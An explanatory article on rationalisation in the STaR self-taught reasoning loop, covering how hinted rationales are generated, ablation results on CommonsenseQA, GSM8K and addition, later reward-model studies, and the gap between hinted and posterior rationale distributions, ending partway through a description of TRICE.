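# Rationalisation in self-taught reasoning: writing rationales backward from a supplied correct answer

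## What rationalisation is and where it enters the STaR training loop

Rationalisation is a way of making training data for language models. A trainer shows a model the correct answer to a problem, asks it to write step-by-step reasoning that reaches this answer, and then trains it on that reasoning as if the answer had never been in the prompt. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used rationalisation in a training loop called the Self-Taught Reasoner, for problems that the model could not solve unaided. Accuracy rose in the paper's experiments, though only very slightly on some tasks. Controlled experiments from 2026 found that such data can also make a strong model worse.

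### Prompts, sampling and fine-tuning

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

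Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time, here "all", so the same model with the same prompt always produces the same text. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often sampling picks a different token from the most likely one. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

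There are two common ways to get such a model to do a particular task. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples, or demonstrations, before the new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further on examples of prompts with good responses, adjusting the parameters so that each next token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. What the model learns from an example therefore depends on what was in the prompt, and rationalisation makes use of this dependence.

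A rationale is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer; many papers call it a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that including rationales in a prompt's demonstrations can lead a model to write its own. In their best-known example, the demonstration is a problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the demonstration gave only the answer, 11, the model answered 27 to a similar question about a cafeteria's apples. When the demonstration included the working (5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote its own working and correctly answered 9. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical rationales.

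### Datasets with answers but no reasoning

A model too small to reason well from a prompt can be fine-tuned on rationales, but this takes thousands of them, and most datasets hold only questions and answers. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, has 9,741 training questions, each with five options and the correct one marked, but it has no explanations of the answers. Paying people to write rationales is expensive, and templates can generate them only for tasks such as long addition, where someone already knows a general method. Few-shot prompting avoids the cost of a rationale dataset, but Zelikman and colleagues note that it usually does worse than fine-tuning on a large set of answers without rationales.

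STaR's solution is to have the model write the rationales itself. It uses GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and starts from a handful of hand-written demonstrations. (The paper gives the number for CommonsenseQA as ten, but its appendix prints seven.) With these in the prompt, GPT-J makes a forward attempt at every training question, writing a rationale and an answer without seeing the correct answer. A final-answer check then keeps only the rationales whose answers are correct. Fine-tuning on these rationales gives a better model, which makes the next round of attempts.

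Nobody reads the reasoning at any point. The check relies on rationales that end in a correct answer being better, on the whole, than those that end in a wrong one. A study by Wei and colleagues gave some support for this at the time. They read 50 rationales from a large model that had correctly answered school mathematics problems, and found the logic sound in 48. But a word problem with a numerical answer is hard to get right by luck. A blind guess on a five-option question is right one time in five, so the same check lets through far more bad reasoning there.

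The loop also needs a model that already has some ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition because its few-shot attempts were not reliably better than chance.

### Why the loop stalls

A problem that the model gets wrong contributes nothing to the next training set. Zelikman and colleagues make the point precisely by comparing their loop with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own output. Let $x_i$ be a problem and $y_i$ its correct answer, and let $r_i$ and $a_i$ be the rationale and answer that the model $M$ writes. The reward $R_i$ is 1 if $a_i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The direction in which to change the parameters so as to raise the expected total reward $J$ is then

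$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[R_i\,\nabla\log p_M(r_i,a_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the texts that the model might write. The second factor in the brackets is the change that would make the written text more probable. The first, the reward, multiplies that change by zero for every failed attempt. The final-answer check does the same by deleting the attempt. (The loop only approximates this formula, since it decodes greedily instead of sampling and takes many training steps on one batch of text.)

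A model trained on the problems it solved may become able to solve similar ones it had failed. This happened in the addition experiments, where the model mastered sums of one length before it made progress on the next. But once a round of training leads to no newly solved problems, the next training set covers the same problems as the last, and improvement stops. Greedy decoding makes this worse, because the same model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked the same question. On CommonsenseQA, the loop without rationalisation ended up training on 69.7% of the questions.

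### Rationalisation, with a worked example

Zelikman and colleagues get past the stall by giving the model the correct answers to the problems it failed. They illustrate the format with a question about where shoppers put their grapes before checking out. Suppose GPT-J answers "fruit market" (e) in its forward attempt. The correct answer is "grocery cart" (b), so the final-answer check discards the attempt.

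The software now builds a second prompt with the same question and options, but adds a hint by placing the word "CORRECT" in brackets after option (b). The demonstrations before the question carry the same mark. The model writes a new rationale in the style of the demonstrations, and the software checks the final answer again. If the answer is (b), the software stores the rationale with the original, unmarked question. The table shows what changes between the prompt and the record, with the rationale slightly reworded.

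| | Prompt for rationalisation | Stored training record |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where do you put your grapes just before checking out? | Where do you put your grapes just before checking out? |
| Option (a) | mouth | mouth |
| Option (b) | grocery cart **(CORRECT)** | grocery cart |
| Option (c) | super market | super market |
| Option (d) | fruit basket | fruit basket |
| Option (e) | fruit market | fruit market |
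| Rationale | Left for the model to write | The answer is where groceries go before the till. A cart makes more sense for holding them than the other options. |
| Answer | Left for the model to write | grocery cart (b) |

STaR removes the mark on the correct answer from the training record before fine-tuning, so the model learns to produce the rationale from the question alone. If the mark stayed, the model would learn to justify whichever option is marked, and test questions have no marks. The record is in a sense false, since it presents the rationale as the work of a model that did not know the answer.

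The wrong first attempt above is invented, because GPT-J never failed the grapes question. That question is one of the hand-written demonstrations, and its rationale comes almost word for word from Wei and colleagues. According to the NeurIPS version of Zelikman and colleagues' paper, it also serves as a demonstration in the rationalisation prompt. The paper's appendix has real cases, which GPT-J produced before any fine-tuning. Asked how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, GPT-J had chosen the wrong answer. With "bark" marked as correct, it wrote that dogs bark to communicate with each other, and gave that answer. Other cases contain less reasoning. Asked what would easily hide a snake, GPT-J only restated the question and gave the marked option, "thick forest", but this rationale passes the check just as the one about dogs does.

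### The algorithm

In compact form, with $M_0=M$ as the original model and $h(x_i,y_i)$ as the problem with the hint added, round $n$ of the loop runs as follows for every problem $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(r_i,a_i) &\leftarrow M_{n-1}(x_i)\\
(r_i',a_i') &\leftarrow M_{n-1}(h(x_i,y_i))\\
F_n &= \{(x_i,r_i,y_i) : a_i=y_i\}\\
H_n &= \{(x_i,r_i',y_i) : a_i\neq y_i \text{ and } a_i'=y_i\}\\
M_n &\leftarrow \text{fine-tune}(M,\ F_n\cup H_n)
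\end{aligned}
$$

The top two lines are the forward attempt and the rationalisation. $F_n$ contains the forward attempts that ended in the correct answer. $H_n$ contains the rationalisations that ended in the correct answer after the forward attempt had failed. The model wrote $r_i'$ in response to the hinted prompt $h(x_i,y_i)$, but the record pairs it with $x_i$ alone, without the hint. Leaving out the second and fourth lines gives the loop without rationalisation. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

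As written, the algorithm generates a hinted rationale for every problem and then throws away those for problems the model had already solved. The accompanying text describes rationalising only the failures, which gives the same training set and takes less computation.

The last line trains $M$, the original model, rather than $M_{n-1}$, the model that just wrote the data. Zelikman and colleagues do this to avoid overfitting, or fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new problems suffers. They do not elaborate, but a model that can solve an easy question will probably solve it again in the next round with much the same rationale, so a single model trained continually would train on near-copies of the same text repeatedly. Restarting from $M$ means that each model trains on only one round's data. It also means that each model influences its successor only through the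 text it writes, and a poor rationale from an early round disappears from the data unless a later model writes something like it again.

The drawback is that each round has to repeat the learning of the rounds before it. In the standard set-up, the first round trains for 40 steps, and each later round trains for 20% more steps than the one before. The thirtieth round takes 7,912 steps, and Zelikman and colleagues stopped increasing the number there in their school mathematics experiments to keep the running time manageable.

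### Where the idea came from

Zelikman and colleagues credit rationalisation to an earlier project on CommonsenseQA. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues showed paid crowdworkers each question with its options and correct answer, and asked them to explain why that answer was the most appropriate. The researchers deleted and re-collected explanations that merely said the answer was the only correct option, but many of the rest were still noisy.

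They then fine-tuned an early GPT model to write such explanations in two settings, which they called reasoning and rationalisation. The reasoning prompt contained the question and options and ended with "commonsense says". The rationalisation prompt also contained the answer and ended with "because". In the reasoning setting, a separate classifier then took the question and explanation as input and selected an option. This beat the best earlier system by about 10 percentage points on the version of the dataset with three options per question. On the harder five-option version, which STaR uses, it scored slightly below the same classifier without explanations.

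Rajani and colleagues regarded their rationalisations as after-the-fact justifications that make a model easier to interpret, not as commonsense reasoning, because the model had the label in its prompt when it wrote them. But explanations written with and without the label were often identical or differed only in word order, and people who read an explanation without its question could guess the answer 42% of the time in either case.

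The human explanations had a similar problem because their writers also knew the answer, and 58% of the explanations contained it. When the classifier also received these explanations at test time, its accuracy rose to about 90%, a comparison that Rajani and colleagues called unfair.

STaR keeps the answer in the prompt but uses the output differently. Rajani and colleagues treated a rationalisation as a comment on an answer already given, whereas STaR uses it as a training example of how to find the answer, a role Rajani and colleagues had reserved for reasoning.

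### From STaR to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The other half of the loop, training a model on its own checked answers, is now common practice. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) kept the separate rounds but replaced greedy decoding with sampling, drawing 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem at temperature 0.7. *Tulu 3* (2024) dropped the rounds and used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes solutions, a program rewards the correct ones, and the parameters change continually. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) calls this method a standard component of language-model training.

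The standard method never shows the model the answer, so the stall has returned. Its most common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and scores each one by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If every solution in a group is wrong, the average is 0, every score is 0 and the parameters do not change. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) calls this dependence on at least one lucky success a fundamental limitation of the approach. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed all 64 attempts at each of 147 out of 2,000 competition problems, so it could learn almost nothing from those 147.

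## How much rationalisation adds: experiments with and without it

Showing a model the answer produces training data for problems it would otherwise fail, but this data does not necessarily make the model better at new problems. An ablation can test whether it does by removing one component of a method, here rationalisation, and measuring the change. Zelikman and colleagues ran their loop with and without rationalisation on three tasks, using GPT-J each time. GPT-J is tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems would gain. These results still make up much of the published evidence on the loop itself.

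### CommonsenseQA

Without rationalisation, the loop reached 68.8% on the 1,221 questions of CommonsenseQA's development set, which the model did not train on. With rationalisation it reached 72.5%, a gain of 3.7 points, or about 45 questions. GPT-J had scored 36.6% with few-shot rationales and no fine-tuning, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, so most of the improvement came from training on checked forward attempts.

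A gap of 45 questions could partly be luck. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies with the choice of test questions. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and for the difference between two accuracies it is the square root of the summed squares:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.688\times 0.312}{1221}+\frac{0.725\times 0.275}{1221}}\approx 0.018.$$

The gain is about two standard errors, so if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 7.3 points, so the true gain could be negligible or twice the reported one.

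This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. If exactly one of the two models was right on a quarter of the questions, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the gain 2.6 standard errors, which is stronger evidence. The published totals are not enough to tell which standard error is closer to the true one.

The result is also less certain because the standard error leaves out variation between training runs, and Zelikman and colleagues report only one result for each version. That result is the best from any round, so each figure probably includes some luck. The model trained with rationalisation scored lower, at 64.9%, on CommonsenseQA's separate test set. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions, since other models also lose five to eight points there, but they give no test score for the loop without rationalisation.

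Rationalisation also enlarged the training set, from 69.7% of the available questions without it to 86.7% with it. Forward attempts supplied 78.2 points of the larger set and rationalisations 8.5 (about 830 questions), so the model solved more of the training questions unaided. Some of that improvement may come from memory rather than better reasoning, because a question added through rationalisation brings its correct answer into the training set, and the model then attempts the same question in the next round without the answer supplied. The development score does not have this problem.

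Forward attempts failed on 21.8% of the questions. Even with the correct option marked in the prompt, GPT-J wrote a rationale that passed the final-answer check for fewer than two in five of these. The remaining 13.3% of the dataset added nothing to the training set, which fits the observation in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) that STaR tends to ignore the hardest questions.

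Another run trained GPT-J on rationalisations alone. It reached 69.2% on this task, practically the same as the 68.8% from forward attempts alone, and training on both did better than either. Zelikman and colleagues expected rationalisation alone to do worse than the combination, because a model that knows the answer can more easily reach it through bad reasoning.

None of these runs shows why the combination helps. Rationalisation adds harder problems and makes the dataset larger, so removing it takes away both effects at once. A fairer baseline would make more forward attempts at the failed problems instead of dropping them.

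### The effect of keeping demonstrations in the training data

The 3.7-point difference depends on whether the trainer keeps the hand-written demonstrations in front of each training question during fine-tuning, as when the model writes its rationales, or leaves them out. This choice is separate from showing the model the answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried both options on CommonsenseQA.

| Demonstrations during fine-tuning | Without rationalisation | With rationalisation | Gain |
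|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 60.9% | 69.9% | 9.0 points |
| Included | 68.8% | 72.5% | 3.7 points |

Without the demonstrations, rationalisation raised the loop's score by 9.0 points from 60.9%, a gain of more than four standard errors. But the loop with neither addition had barely beaten GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone (60.0%), so repeatedly writing and checking rationales had achieved almost nothing. Keeping the demonstrations raised the 60.9% by 7.9 points, nearly as much as rationalisation did. Both additions together raised it by 11.6 points, well short of the 16.9 expected if their effects added up.

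The two additions therefore seem to overlap, though it is not clear how. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that keeping demonstrations in the prompt while the model writes its rationales limits "drift", where later rationales look less and less like the original examples. Rationalisation may partly make up for whatever goes wrong without the demonstrations. The difference between the two gains, 5.3 points, is only about two standard errors, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, anyone who reports a large gain from rationalisation should first show that the loop worked properly without it.

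### School mathematics

GSM8K is a set of word problems for schoolchildren, each taking two to eight steps of calculation. The loop scored 10.1% on its 1,319 test problems without rationalisation and 10.7% with it, compared with 5.8% for GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone. The loop clearly helped, but Zelikman and colleagues say that rationalisation did not substantially improve the result.

The gain of 0.6 points amounts to eight more problems solved. Its standard error is 1.2 points, so the gain is well within the noise. It is also smaller than the fluctuation within a single run, where accuracy sometimes fell by as much as 0.8 points between rounds.

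The two results also came after different amounts of training. The result without rationalisation came after 36 rounds, and the result with it came after ten more. Those ten rounds alone could have produced an improvement of this size. The share of training problems included in the training set rose from 25.0% to 28.7%, but rationalisations made up only 0.5 points of the total. The rest of the rise came from forward attempts.

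Rationalisation added solutions for only about 37 of the 7,473 training problems, or half a percent, although forward attempts had failed on more than 5,000. GPT-J could almost never write a solution that reached the correct number, even when the number was in the prompt. A multiple-choice answer can be justified with a sentence about everyday things, whereas a word problem needs a chain of calculations that leads to the correct number. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether rationalised solutions are good training data for mathematics, because the model had hardly any to train on.

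### Addition

Rationalisation made its most visible difference on addition. GPT-J had to add two numbers of one to five digits, writing out its working column by column on a "scratchpad". The hint was the correct sum, placed before the scratchpad. With few-shot prompting, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round of training with rationalisation, it got 32% right.

Zelikman and colleagues also found that, with rationalisation, the model learned sums of many lengths at the same time, though not equally well, instead of having to master one length before the next. It reached 89.5% accuracy overall after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums with no working shown.

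Addition is close to an ideal case for rationalisation, partly because the answer supplies most of the working. In 57 + 68 = 125, the scratchpad builds up the result from the right, as 5, then 25, then 125. A model that has already seen 125 can copy these digits and has to work out only the carries. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that this lets the model write scratchpads for longer sums early on, which then enter the training set. Checking the final answer also catches errors in the working more easily than on CommonsenseQA, because a wrong scratchpad usually leads to a wrong sum.

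However, the two versions trained for different numbers of steps. With rationalisation, the first round had 300 training steps and each later round had 20 more than the one before. If the loop without rationalisation followed the standard schedule, which starts at 40 steps, the first round with rationalisation had 7.5 times as many. The two schedules would be almost level by round 16, at 600 steps with rationalisation and 616 without, so the mismatch affects the early rounds most, when rationalisation looks best.

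The training schedules differed because, without rationalisation, the early training set consisted almost entirely of one-digit sums, and 300 steps on those led to overfitting. Rationalisation added enough sums with more digits to make the longer schedule workable. This can fairly be counted as a benefit of the method, but the comparison then measures the combined effect of rationalisation and the extra training it permits. A speed-up early in training is also different from a higher final accuracy.

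In a later experiment, Zelikman and colleagues began adding longer sums to the training data at about the twentieth round. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on. This run used rationalisation throughout, and there was no matching run without it.

### The human preference study

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to judge the rationales. They took 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with few-shot prompting and after training with STaR, and gave each crowdworker ten of them. For each question, the crowdworkers ranked three rationales: one from the few-shot model, one from the STaR-trained model, and one written by a person for Rajani and colleagues' dataset. They were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the few-shot model's than the reverse (p = 0.039), and 74% more likely to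 prefer it to the human one (p < 0.001).

The trained model in this study came from the loop without rationalisation, which trains only on forward attempts, so the result is not evidence that rationalisation improves reasoning. The questions were also ones that GPT-J could already answer, whereas rationalisation is meant for questions the model gets wrong.

The win over human writers means little in any case, because some of the human explanations were poor. For a question about where fungus grows, the human explanation for "cave" was that rivers flow through valleys. That sentence appears more than 400 times in one version of that dataset. Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that their model explains as well as people do, and they take the result as a sign that good explanations are hard to collect.

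### Later comparisons

Few later papers run the loop both with and without rationalisation. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaSTaR* that many methods based on STaR have dropped rationalisation and sample more forward attempts per problem instead. Their version of the loop uses rationalisation on four datasets, covering science questions, common sense, causal reasoning and inference from text. They switched it off for two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and SVAMP, because it "meaningfully degrades performance".

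For GSM8K they used Qwen 2.5 3B, which has half as many parameters as GPT-J but is much newer. The outcome may have differed because GPT-J could rationalise only a few dozen problems, too few to do much good or harm. A model that can write a plausible solution to most problems once it knows the answer would fill far more of its training set with such solutions.

Koh and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with hard problems in general. They compared a version of the loop that favours hard problems with one that does not, and had GPT-4o read 100 of the rationales each version kept. Favouring hard problems increased false positives, meaning correct answers with flawed reasoning, by an average of 9% across four datasets. Covering more of the training problems can therefore worsen the reasoning in the rationales kept for training.

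Two other papers measure the effect in reward models, which judge other models' responses. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to read two responses, write a rationale and pick the response that a dataset marks as better. In one version, the model made a forward attempt at each comparison and trained on the attempts that ended in the correct choice. In the other, the prompt identified the better response, and the model wrote an explanation and trained on it. Each version trained for three rounds, using a new third of the data each time. They ran both versions separately on two datasets, UltraFeedback (general instructions) and UltraInteract (mathematics, code and logic). They tested each model on held-out data from its own dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

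Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a mixture of critiques written with and without a hint. For each set of responses, their model wrote several critiques without a hint and one more with the best response named in the prompt. They then removed each kind of critique from the data in turn.

| Source | Model | Test | Without | With | Difference | Runs reported per version |
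|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | CommonsenseQA, demonstrations included | 68.8 | 72.5 | +3.7 | 1 |
| Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | CommonsenseQA, demonstrations left out | 60.9 | 69.9 | +9.0 | 1 |
| Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | GSM8K | 10.1 | 10.7 | +0.6 | 1 |
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback, after training on it | 66.1 | 71.2 | +5.1 | 1 |
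| Mahan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, after training on UltraFeedback | 75.5 | 67.6 | −7.9 | 1 |
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraInteract, after training on it | 78.1 | 90.4 | +12.3 | 1 |
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, after training on UltraInteract | 70.5 | 58.2 | −12.3 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | Average of four reward-model benchmarks | 68.0 | 68.8 | +0.8 | 1 |

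Training Llama on explanations of a known answer improved its accuracy on the kind of data it had trained on but lowered it elsewhere, and the loss grew with each round. After training on UltraInteract, the model scored 58.2% on RewardBench, where random guessing between two responses would score 50%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations are off-policy, meaning that they differ from what the model writes when it judges without being given the answer. If so, on unfamiliar tasks the model would fall back on rationales unlike those it had trained on.

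This is not a clean test of STaR's rationalisation, though. The explanations replaced the forward attempts for every comparison, whereas STaR uses rationalisation only where the forward attempt fails. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was also 20 times higher for the explanations. That alone could make the model fit the training data more closely and forget more of everything else.

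Another of their experiments gives the off-policy explanation some independent support. A Llama model trained entirely on forward rationales from GPT-4 also did worse on RewardBench than one trained on its own rationales, although GPT-4 had not seen the answers. But its accuracy on UltraFeedback fell too, whereas the explanations had raised accuracy there. Separating these causes requires an experiment that varies only whether the writer saw the answer, which is the purpose of the controlled tests from 2026.

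Mahan and colleagues also learned from failures in another way, by training a third version on both correct and incorrect forward attempts to make the correct ones more probable relative to the incorrect ones. After three rounds on UltraFeedback, it scored 72.1% on that dataset and 79.2% on RewardBench. It gained slightly more on UltraFeedback than the version that used explanations and avoided that version's loss elsewhere. On UltraInteract, it gained less than that version (85.6% against 90.4%) but kept far more of its accuracy on RewardBench.

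The experiment with Gemma is closer to STaR's mixture, and its gain is small. Hinted critiques alone raised the average score from 66.1 to 67.4, unhinted ones alone raised it to 68.0, and both together raised it to 68.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hinted critiques helped less because some of them reached the known answer by shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The 0.8 points gained by adding hinted critiques to unhinted ones are hard to interpret. The unhinted data left out comparisons that the model always got right, while the hinted data kept them, so the hinted data added easy cases as well as hard ones. The gain is also smaller than the full point by which the finished model's score changed when it was switched from greedy decoding to sampling.

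Subsequent reinforcement learning may shrink such gains further. After Liu and colleagues applied it, the model scored 69.9 with the earlier fine-tuning on critiques and 68.7 without it. The two kinds of critique together thus added 1.2 points, down from 2.7 before reinforcement learning.

Researchers still use rationalisation without testing it separately. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model to classify security alerts as malicious or benign, using a loop built on AdaSTaR that applies rationalisation to the model's failures. The loop raised accuracy on 42,686 test alerts from 66.1% to 76.0%. Reinforcement learning without the loop reached 81.7%, and the loop followed by reinforcement learning reached 82.6%. The loop therefore added 9.9 points on its own but only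 0.9 when reinforcement learning followed. It also raised the share of malicious alerts that the final system flagged with high confidence from 44.8% to 53.0%. Khanna and colleagues did not test the loop without rationalisation, so rationalisation's share of these gains is unknown.

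## What a model samples from when it is shown the answer

A model that is shown the answer $y$ to a problem $x$ does not in general sample its rationale $r$ from $p(r\mid x,y)$, as probability theory defines that distribution. Zelikman and colleagues justify rationalisation by saying that a forward attempt samples from $p(r\mid x)$, while a model with $y in its prompt samples from $p(r\mid x,y)$, which may be a better distribution to search. The difference between $p(r\mid x,y)$ and the distribution the model actually samples from explains how a rationale can pass the final-answer check and still be a bad training example.

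### Three distributions

From here on, let $r$ be everything the model writes, including its final answer, and let $c(r,y)$ be 1 if that answer is $y$ and 0 otherwise.

The unaided distribution, $p(r\mid x)$, gives the probability of each rationale when the prompt contains only the question. Adding up the probabilities of all the rationales that end correctly gives the pass rate, the chance that a single forward attempt succeeds:

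$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,c(r,y).$$

The posterior, $p(r\mid x,y)$, is what remains after deleting every rationale that ends in a wrong answer and scaling up the rest so that they sum to 1:

$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\,c(r,y)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

The scaling leaves the odds between correct rationales unchanged. If the unaided model is 200 times as likely to write one correct rationale as another, the first is also 200 times as likely under the posterior. Making forward attempts until one ends correctly produces a sample from the posterior, but at a pass rate of 2% this takes 50 attempts on average.

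The third distribution, $q(r\mid x,y)$, is the probability of $r$ under the hinted model, which is the same model with the answer in its prompt. It need not match the distribution obtained by sampling rationales without the answer and discarding those that fail to reach it. People who write with the answer in front of them often justify it rather than work it out, and a model trained on their text may do the same.

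Many papers still treat the model prompted with the answer as if it sampled from the posterior. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) does this, and uses the prompted model as an ideal for the unaided model to imitate. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) justifies the substitution by arguing that each token of the reasoning can draw on the question, the answer and the earlier reasoning, just as it could in a model built to sample from the posterior. But access to the same information does not produce the same probabilities, which depend on what the model learned in training. That paper's method also has to tell the model to make its reasoning look self-derived, so that it does not simply use the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two distributions as different and trains the model prompted with the answer to come closer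 to the posterior.

### An example with two correct rationales

Suppose the unaided model can reach the correct answer to a problem in only two ways. It writes a sound derivation with probability 0.02, and a rationale that merely asserts the answer with probability 0.0001. The pass rate is therefore 0.0201, and the posterior probability of the derivation, given a correct answer, is 0.02/0.0201, or 99.5%.

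Now suppose that the hinted model always ends correctly, but writes the assertion 90% of the time, since the answer is there to copy.

| Rationale | Unaided, $p(r\mid x)$ | Posterior, $p(r\mid x,y)$ | Hinted, $q(r\mid x,y)$ | Weight, $p(r\mid x)/q(r\mid x,y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 0.02 | 99.5% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Bare assertion | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.00011 |
| All with wrong answers | 0.9799 | 0% | 0% | – |

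The last column contains importance weights, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Each sample counts in proportion to its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Of 1,000 hinted rationales, about 100 are derivations with a total weight of 20, and about 900 are assertions with a total weight of 0.1. The derivations therefore get 99.5% of the weight, the same share they have in the posterior.

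Without the weights, each of the 1,000 records counts equally, so a student that fits them perfectly will assert the answer nine times out of ten. It will be right on this problem because the records contain the answer, but it will have learned to state an answer before working one out, and on a new problem it will have no answer to copy. The final-answer check cannot prevent this because both rationales pass it.

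Zelikman and colleagues come close to this correction when they suggest viewing rationalisation as an off-policy estimate, in which the hinted model supplies rationales for the unaided one, but they leave the connection to future work. Their algorithm does not weight the rationales. It also decodes greedily, so in this example the hinted model would probably write the assertion every time.

A hint can save a lot of sampling even when it mostly produces bad rationales, provided that the trainer can compute the weights reliably. In this example, the 1,000 hinted rationales are, after weighting, as informative as about 101 samples from the posterior, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). A thousand forward attempts would give only about 20 correct rationales.

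### Why the objective neglects hard problems

The posterior is the right target if the aim is to make correct answers more probable. The usual way to fit a model to data is to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives them, here $\log p(y\mid x)$. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument, and the derivative of $p(r\mid x)$ is $p(r\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(r\mid x)$. Therefore

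$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_r c(r,y)\,\nabla p(r\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=\sum_r\frac{c(r,y)\,p(r\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p(r\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x,y)\,\nabla\log p(r\mid x).$$

Each term on the right is the change that would make one rationale more probable, weighted by that rationale's posterior probability. The trainer should therefore sample rationales from the posterior and fine-tune on them.

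STaR's own objective is the expected reward, which for one problem is simply the pass rate. Its gradient is the same average multiplied by the pass rate:

$$\nabla p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x).$$

A problem the model solves 90% of the time therefore has 45 times the weight of one it solves 2% of the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives these weights for several training methods. The table gives them as multipliers of the posterior average, where $p$ is the pass rate.

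| Objective | Weight of a problem | At a pass rate of 90% | At a pass rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $p$ | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| GRPO, with scores divided by their standard deviation | $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rationalisation partly makes up for the low weight of hard problems. To see how, replace STaR's greedy decoding with one sampled forward attempt and, if that fails, one hinted attempt that passes the check with probability $s$. The average update for a problem is then

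$$p(y\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}\big[\nabla\log p(r\mid x)\big]+\big(1-p(y\mid x)\big)\,s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{hinted}}\big[\nabla\log p(r\mid x)\big],$$

where the second average covers only hinted rationales that pass. If they always pass, every problem has a total weight of 1, as it does under the log-likelihood. But at a pass rate of 2%, 98% of that weight falls on rationales from the hinted model. The harder the problem, the more the student learns from the wrong distribution. If hinted attempts often fail too, as they did on CommonsenseQA, hard problems also stay underweighted.

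A trainer can restore the weight without showing the answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that sampling until a correct answer turns up, and then training on it, comes close to maximising the log-likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes a smaller change to standard reinforcement learning, dividing each problem's update by the number of correct attempts instead of all attempts. With Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, and during training the models found at least one correct solution to a larger share of the problems. But as with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails.

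### TRICE: hinted rationales as a temporary fallback

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues designed a training method around the posterior in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. The method, TRICE, uses a hint only to get started:

1. It stores one rationale for each training problem, which may come from a hinted prompt.
2. At each training step it takes a batch of problems and makes one new forward attempt at each, sampling at temperature 1.
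3. If the new attempt is correct, it replaces the stored rationale. If not, the old one stays.
4. The model trains on the stored rationales that end correctly, and the cycle repeats.

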